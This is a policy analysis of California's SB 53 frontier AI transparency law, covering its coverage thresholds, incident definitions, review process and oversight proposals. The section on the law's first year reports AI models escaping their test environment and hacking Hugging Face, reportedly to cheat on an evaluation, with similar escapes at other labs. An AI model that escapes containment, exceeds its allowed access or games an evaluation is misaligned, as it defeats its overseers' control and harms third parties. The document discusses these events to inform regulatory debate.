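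Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Because it covers so few, the state would learn noticeably less if one of them chose to stay below the threshold.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has a more serious complaint, about protection rather than size. It calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for a federal law, and quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough." Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, and nothing requires those commitments to be any good. A company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. If it found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, the law itself would not require it to reduce that risk.

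The complaint is largely accurate. A company must apply the safeguards it promises in its framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In the law's defense, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write technical standards into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out independent checks, which could test whether companies keep their promises without setting what those promises should be.

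Tougher duties would also make errors in the threshold more costly, especially if the law could stop a release, as SB 1047 would have.

The case for sparing small developers also depends on how heavy the duties are. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the thresholds as a way to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks, without burdening smaller companies and less capable systems. OpenAI's experience gives some support to this concern about burden. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said tighter security for training and testing its models had taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, pointed out that OpenAI could absorb such work and delays more easily than its competitors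 might.

But those costs come from securing models, and SB 53 mostly leaves security to the company. The basic duties for frontier developers cost far less to meet. Listing a model's languages, intended uses and restrictions might take an afternoon, and many developers publish this information anyway. The burden on small companies is therefore a good reason not to extend the full framework to them, but a poor reason not to require incident reports or a short report on a powerful model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. A better objection to extending the basic report is that it would reveal almost nothing about how dangerous a model is.

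New York's RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law also target the most powerful models, so neither seems likely to cover the smaller or specialized models that SB 53 leaves out.

### The law's first year

The best-known AI safety failure of 2026 fell outside SB 53's reporting rule for a reason unrelated to model size. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

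None of this triggered the law's disclosure rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold. Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The escape arguably came close to meeting that condition, but the state evidently disagreed.

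Changes to the bill in summer 2025 narrowed the incident definition by requiring some types of incident to result in actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators had argued at length over which developers to cover, but which events those developers had to report mattered more in the law's first year. Wiener told Mission Local that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake.

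OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen it. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose confidential data, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These changes would have directly addressed the July hack. They would not cover a smaller model with the same skills, because OpenAI's proposal, like SB 53, applies only to frontier models.

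The state has not relied on SB 53's incident rule alone. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents. In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). SB 53 leaves developers' obligations under other laws intact, so the state can still sue over harm that the statute's definitions don't cover, including harm from a small or specialized model. But lawsuits usually follow the harm, while SB 53 was supposed to give the state some warning beforehand.

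## How California can revise the definitions

SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million will become outdated. Newsom had insisted in 2024 that any framework keep pace with the technology, and Bommasani and colleagues wanted lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology (CDT) to report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, recommending whether and how to update the law's three main definitions, but CDT can't change them itself.

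### Who could change the scope

Wiener's two bills tried three different arrangements.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Government Operations Agency | Attorney General | CDT |
| Who decides | The agency, if the Board of Frontier Models approves | Attorney General | The Legislature and the governor |
| What can change without a new law | The compute thresholds | The whole definition of a large developer | Nothing |
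| If nobody acts | The starting values stay | The 10^26 test stays | Both numbers stay |

SB 1047 would have involved a specialist board that, according to LegiPlex, would have been independent of the California Department of Technology (CDT), which now reviews SB 53's definitions. CDT usually approves and oversees the state's information technology projects. SB 53 gives it no power to demand figures from developers, so it has to rely on what they publish or volunteer and on what other agencies pass along.

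The July text came closest to what the experts wanted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that the Attorney General might base a new definition on model capabilities or money rather than on compute alone. The committee wrote in its summary that the bill permitted new regulations, but in its commentary that the bill required them. This difference mattered little, because the original definition would have stayed in force until a regulation replaced it.

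Under that version, the Attorney General would also have received developers' incident reports and could have used them to revise the definition. Under the signed law, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and whistleblowers' reports to the Attorney General. Either office may pass reports on to other state agencies, but neither has to send them to CDT.

In September, Wiener dropped the Attorney General's power to revise the definitions, one of the changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed as concessions to the bill's opponents. The committee wrote that the California Department of Technology (CDT) "may offer guidance" on scope, but the final text requires CDT to tell legislators by a fixed date each year whether the thresholds still make sense. This requirement adds nothing to the Legislature's legal powers, since it can amend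 any statute at any time, but it does guarantee a regular review.

### What CDT has to aim for

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, "frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies "who are themselves at the frontier", and "large frontier developer" to those that are also well-resourced.

Under these targets, CDT is to track the leading companies rather than the level of danger, and the two aims would move the compute threshold in opposite directions. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expects more models to cross a fixed threshold as computing improves and investment continues, and treats the yearly review as the remedy for this "scope creep". Epoch AI's projections support this concern. To keep the law focused on the leading companies, CDT would at some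 point have to recommend a higher threshold.

The Assembly committee defended a flexible scope in July 2025 for the opposite reason, that better methods may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. At the historical rate of progress, keeping up with those methods would already have meant cutting the threshold to about 10^25. Under the enacted targets, CDT has good grounds for raising the threshold but rather weak grounds for cutting it.

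"Frontier" can refer to ability as well as size, so CDT could recommend adding a benchmark test, like the one in SB 1047's first version, without going beyond its mandate. Such a test could cover models like Kimi K2.5, which had benchmark scores close to the frontier but was trained with far less compute than frontier models. CDT could also recommend an expiry date for frontier developer status. Under the current law, a company that has trained a model above the threshold keeps that status indefinitely, even if it later falls far behind.

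The three definitions that CDT must review all depend on the term "foundation model," which CDT is not required to review. Specialized models, such as one that only designs proteins, are therefore outside both the law and the review.

### Where the factors came from

In making its recommendations, CDT must take five things into account. Two resemble factors in SB 1047, and three resemble the experts' practical tests.

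| Factor | Closest source |
|---|---|
| Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules | SB 1047, which mentioned federal rules |
| Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies | SB 1047 |
| Whether developers can tell, before training or release, that the law will cover them | The report's determination time |
| How complicated it is to work out whom and what the law covers | The report's measurability, in part |
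| Whether anyone other than the developer can check | The report's external verifiability |

The last row uses the experts' term. The fourth row matches less closely, because measurability also included agreement on how to measure. A rule that covered any model solving 20 of 100 hacking tasks would be simple to apply, but people could argue for years about whether those were the right tasks.

SB 1047 would have required the agency to consider how much compute had gone into models that looked likely to cause severe harm, one factor on its list that SB 53 lacks. None of SB 53's five factors concerns how well a definition tracks danger, except for a reference to thresholds that others use to manage catastrophic risk. The experts had wanted lawmakers to match a threshold to its purpose first and apply the practical tests second. SB 53's general instruction to consider evidence relevant to the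 law's purposes partly serves that aim, but less explicitly.

The omission favors the status quo. If CDT simply scored the alternatives on the last three factors, compute and revenue would probably score higher than the capability tests that the experts called promising. The law doesn't require that result, since it calls for earlier and simpler determinations only "if possible".

The first factor became stronger between July and September. As the committee described the July text, the Attorney General only had to consider federal thresholds. CDT must now align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, so far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. It has had little to align with. The 2026 federal testing framework leaves the choice of "covered frontier models" to a classified process. That is probably not a definition in a law or regulation, and CDT could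 hardly align with unpublished criteria.

### What became of the clause on smaller developers

The July text had a separate procedure for the danger Newsom had predicted. If the Attorney General determined that less well-resourced developers, or developers significantly behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to promptly send the Legislature a report with a proposal for managing that risk. The same clause barred the Attorney General from adding those developers to the definition, which only a new law could do.

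The duty to report disappeared in September, but the restriction more or less remained. CDT's targets limit its recommendations to the frontier, much as the July clause limited the Attorney General's regulations. The concern is still in finding (n), but without a procedure, and nobody in state government now has the job of determining when smaller developers have become dangerous enough to need a law.

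The Legislature may still learn about such a danger indirectly. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Because whistleblowers at frontier developers can report dangers from foundation models of any size, the Attorney General's summary might be the first official document to mention a dangerous small model. But it will give only anonymous totals and won't include a proposal.

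### The European alternative

The experts cited the EU's AI Act as their example of a flexible scope. As they described it in 2025, the act's default criterion for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Under Annex XIII, the regulator also considers a model's parameters, the size of its data set, the cost, time or energy of training, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and its reach among business and individual users. A scientific panel can also send the regulator a "qualified alert" about a model that meets none of the numerical criteria.

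The Assembly committee quoted this passage at length and wrote that SB 53 drew inspiration from the EU's act. The bill most resembled the act in its July version, which would have let the Attorney General use criteria other than compute. The resemblance was still limited, because the Attorney General would have rewritten a general definition, whereas the European regulator can single out a particular model.

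Suppose that in March 2027 a company with $50 million in revenue releases a general model that can build working exploits. The company trained it with 5 × 10^24 operations for about $10 million.

| Design | What could happen |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The agency could lower the compute threshold, but the model would still fail the $100 million cost test |
| SB 53, July 2025 | The Attorney General would have to send the Legislature a proposal after finding a substantial catastrophic risk |
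| SB 53 as signed | CDT could raise the matter in its report of January 2028, if it regards the model as being at the frontier |
| EU AI Act | The scientific panel could send an alert, and the regulator could then designate the model |

Only the European design could cover this model without new legislation, but someone on the panel would have to notice the model, the regulator would have to agree, and officials would have to weigh the annex's long list of unranked criteria.

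### Speed, control and legal certainty

SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect. On the same schedule, a recommendation CDT makes on 1 January 2027 would change the law in January 2028. If legislators waited for CDT's next report, the model in the example could go uncovered until January 2029, 22 months after its release. By comparison, open-weight models were matching the best closed ones on cyber tasks within four to seven months. Legislators don't have to wait for the report, and they can put an urgent bill into effect immediately with a two-thirds vote, but this would take more agreement than an ordinary update.

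An official with rulemaking power could revise the definitions faster. A new definition from the Attorney General might have been in force around the time CDT's first advice is due. Arnold and Bernardo warned the experts that exact numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete, which is a reason to let someone change them quickly.

The main argument for leaving the decision to the Legislature is that large frontier developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and elected representatives usually decide who should face such penalties. The July design also would have let one office choose both whom to cover and whom to sue, a weakness that arose because only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. SB 1047 had avoided this by leaving the definition to an agency and a board. But Californians elect their Attorney General, so the July design was more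 democratic than giving the decision to an appointed official would have been.

Legal certainty seems a weaker argument for the signed version. If the rules changed every January, a developer could start a training run under one definition and finish it under another, which would be disruptive. But the state could prevent this by applying each new definition only to runs that begin after its adoption. A regulation can give developers the notice they need as well as a statute can.

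Differences between states are a more serious source of uncertainty. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points to Michigan's House Bill 4668, which uses spending thresholds instead of compute. The bill covers companies that spend at least $100 million a year and have spent at least $5 million on a single model. If five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, developers would have to check each one. The foundation wants states to follow the same national and international standards. That would be sensible if such standards existed, but California currently uses 10^26 operations, the EU's default is 10^25, and the federal criteria are secret. California could therefore cite alignment as a reason to keep its number or to cut it tenfold.

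As a compromise between the July text and the signed law, California could let an agency adjust the compute threshold within limits, perhaps by up to a factor of ten, and leave any change in what is measured to the Legislature. The agency could then respond quickly as the threshold becomes outdated, which is the most predictable problem with the definition. This would not address small, specialized models, which need a different definition.

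### Where things stood in December 2026

The California Department of Technology (CDT) opened a consultation in the first half of 2026. Its page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invited comments on each of the three definitions and promised information sessions. CDT said it would review only comments that arrived before 1 June. That deadline fell before the Hugging Face hack in July, and before OpenAI's request to strengthen the law and the release of GLM-5.3 in August. CDT has to assess recent evidence, so it can still consider these events, but without the public's comments on them.

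As of August, the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in the State of California's list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature showed no filing by CDT. The first report is due within weeks. In their November guide to carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues include the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years.

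Newsom has meanwhile started a second, faster review focused on duties. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency, CDT's parent, until 16 November to advise on changes to the AI safety laws. He asked about independent verifiers stationed inside large frontier developers, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include loss-of-control events like the recent ones. The order doesn't cover the three definitions that CDT is reviewing, and neither do the two AI laws he had signed earlier that month, which deal with independent verifiers and auditors. Those laws could still affect later reviews, because test results will rate much better on external verifiability than they do now if the state has trustworthy verifiers by 2028.

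The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", require independent testing throughout training and release, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. Taken literally, "all AI companies" would include the protein laboratory and the small startup, and SB 53's thresholds would matter much less. The wording may just be loose, since the announcement also mentions oversight of "powerful" models. If legislators adopt duties this heavy, they will need to decide which companies the duties cover. Alondra Nelson, who had argued in 2024 that no single threshold is adequate, was one of the four outside experts who advised the agency.

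Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. CDT's report is due at almost the same time, so its advice could go straight into a bill that legislators already want to pass, an opportunity that yearly reports to a legislature usually don't have.

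Congress could make CDT's recommendations moot by barring states from regulating frontier developers, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal law that only defined frontier models would leave SB 53 in force and guide CDT's recommendations. Newsom wrote in September that federal action was "not forthcoming", and in November he urged Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.
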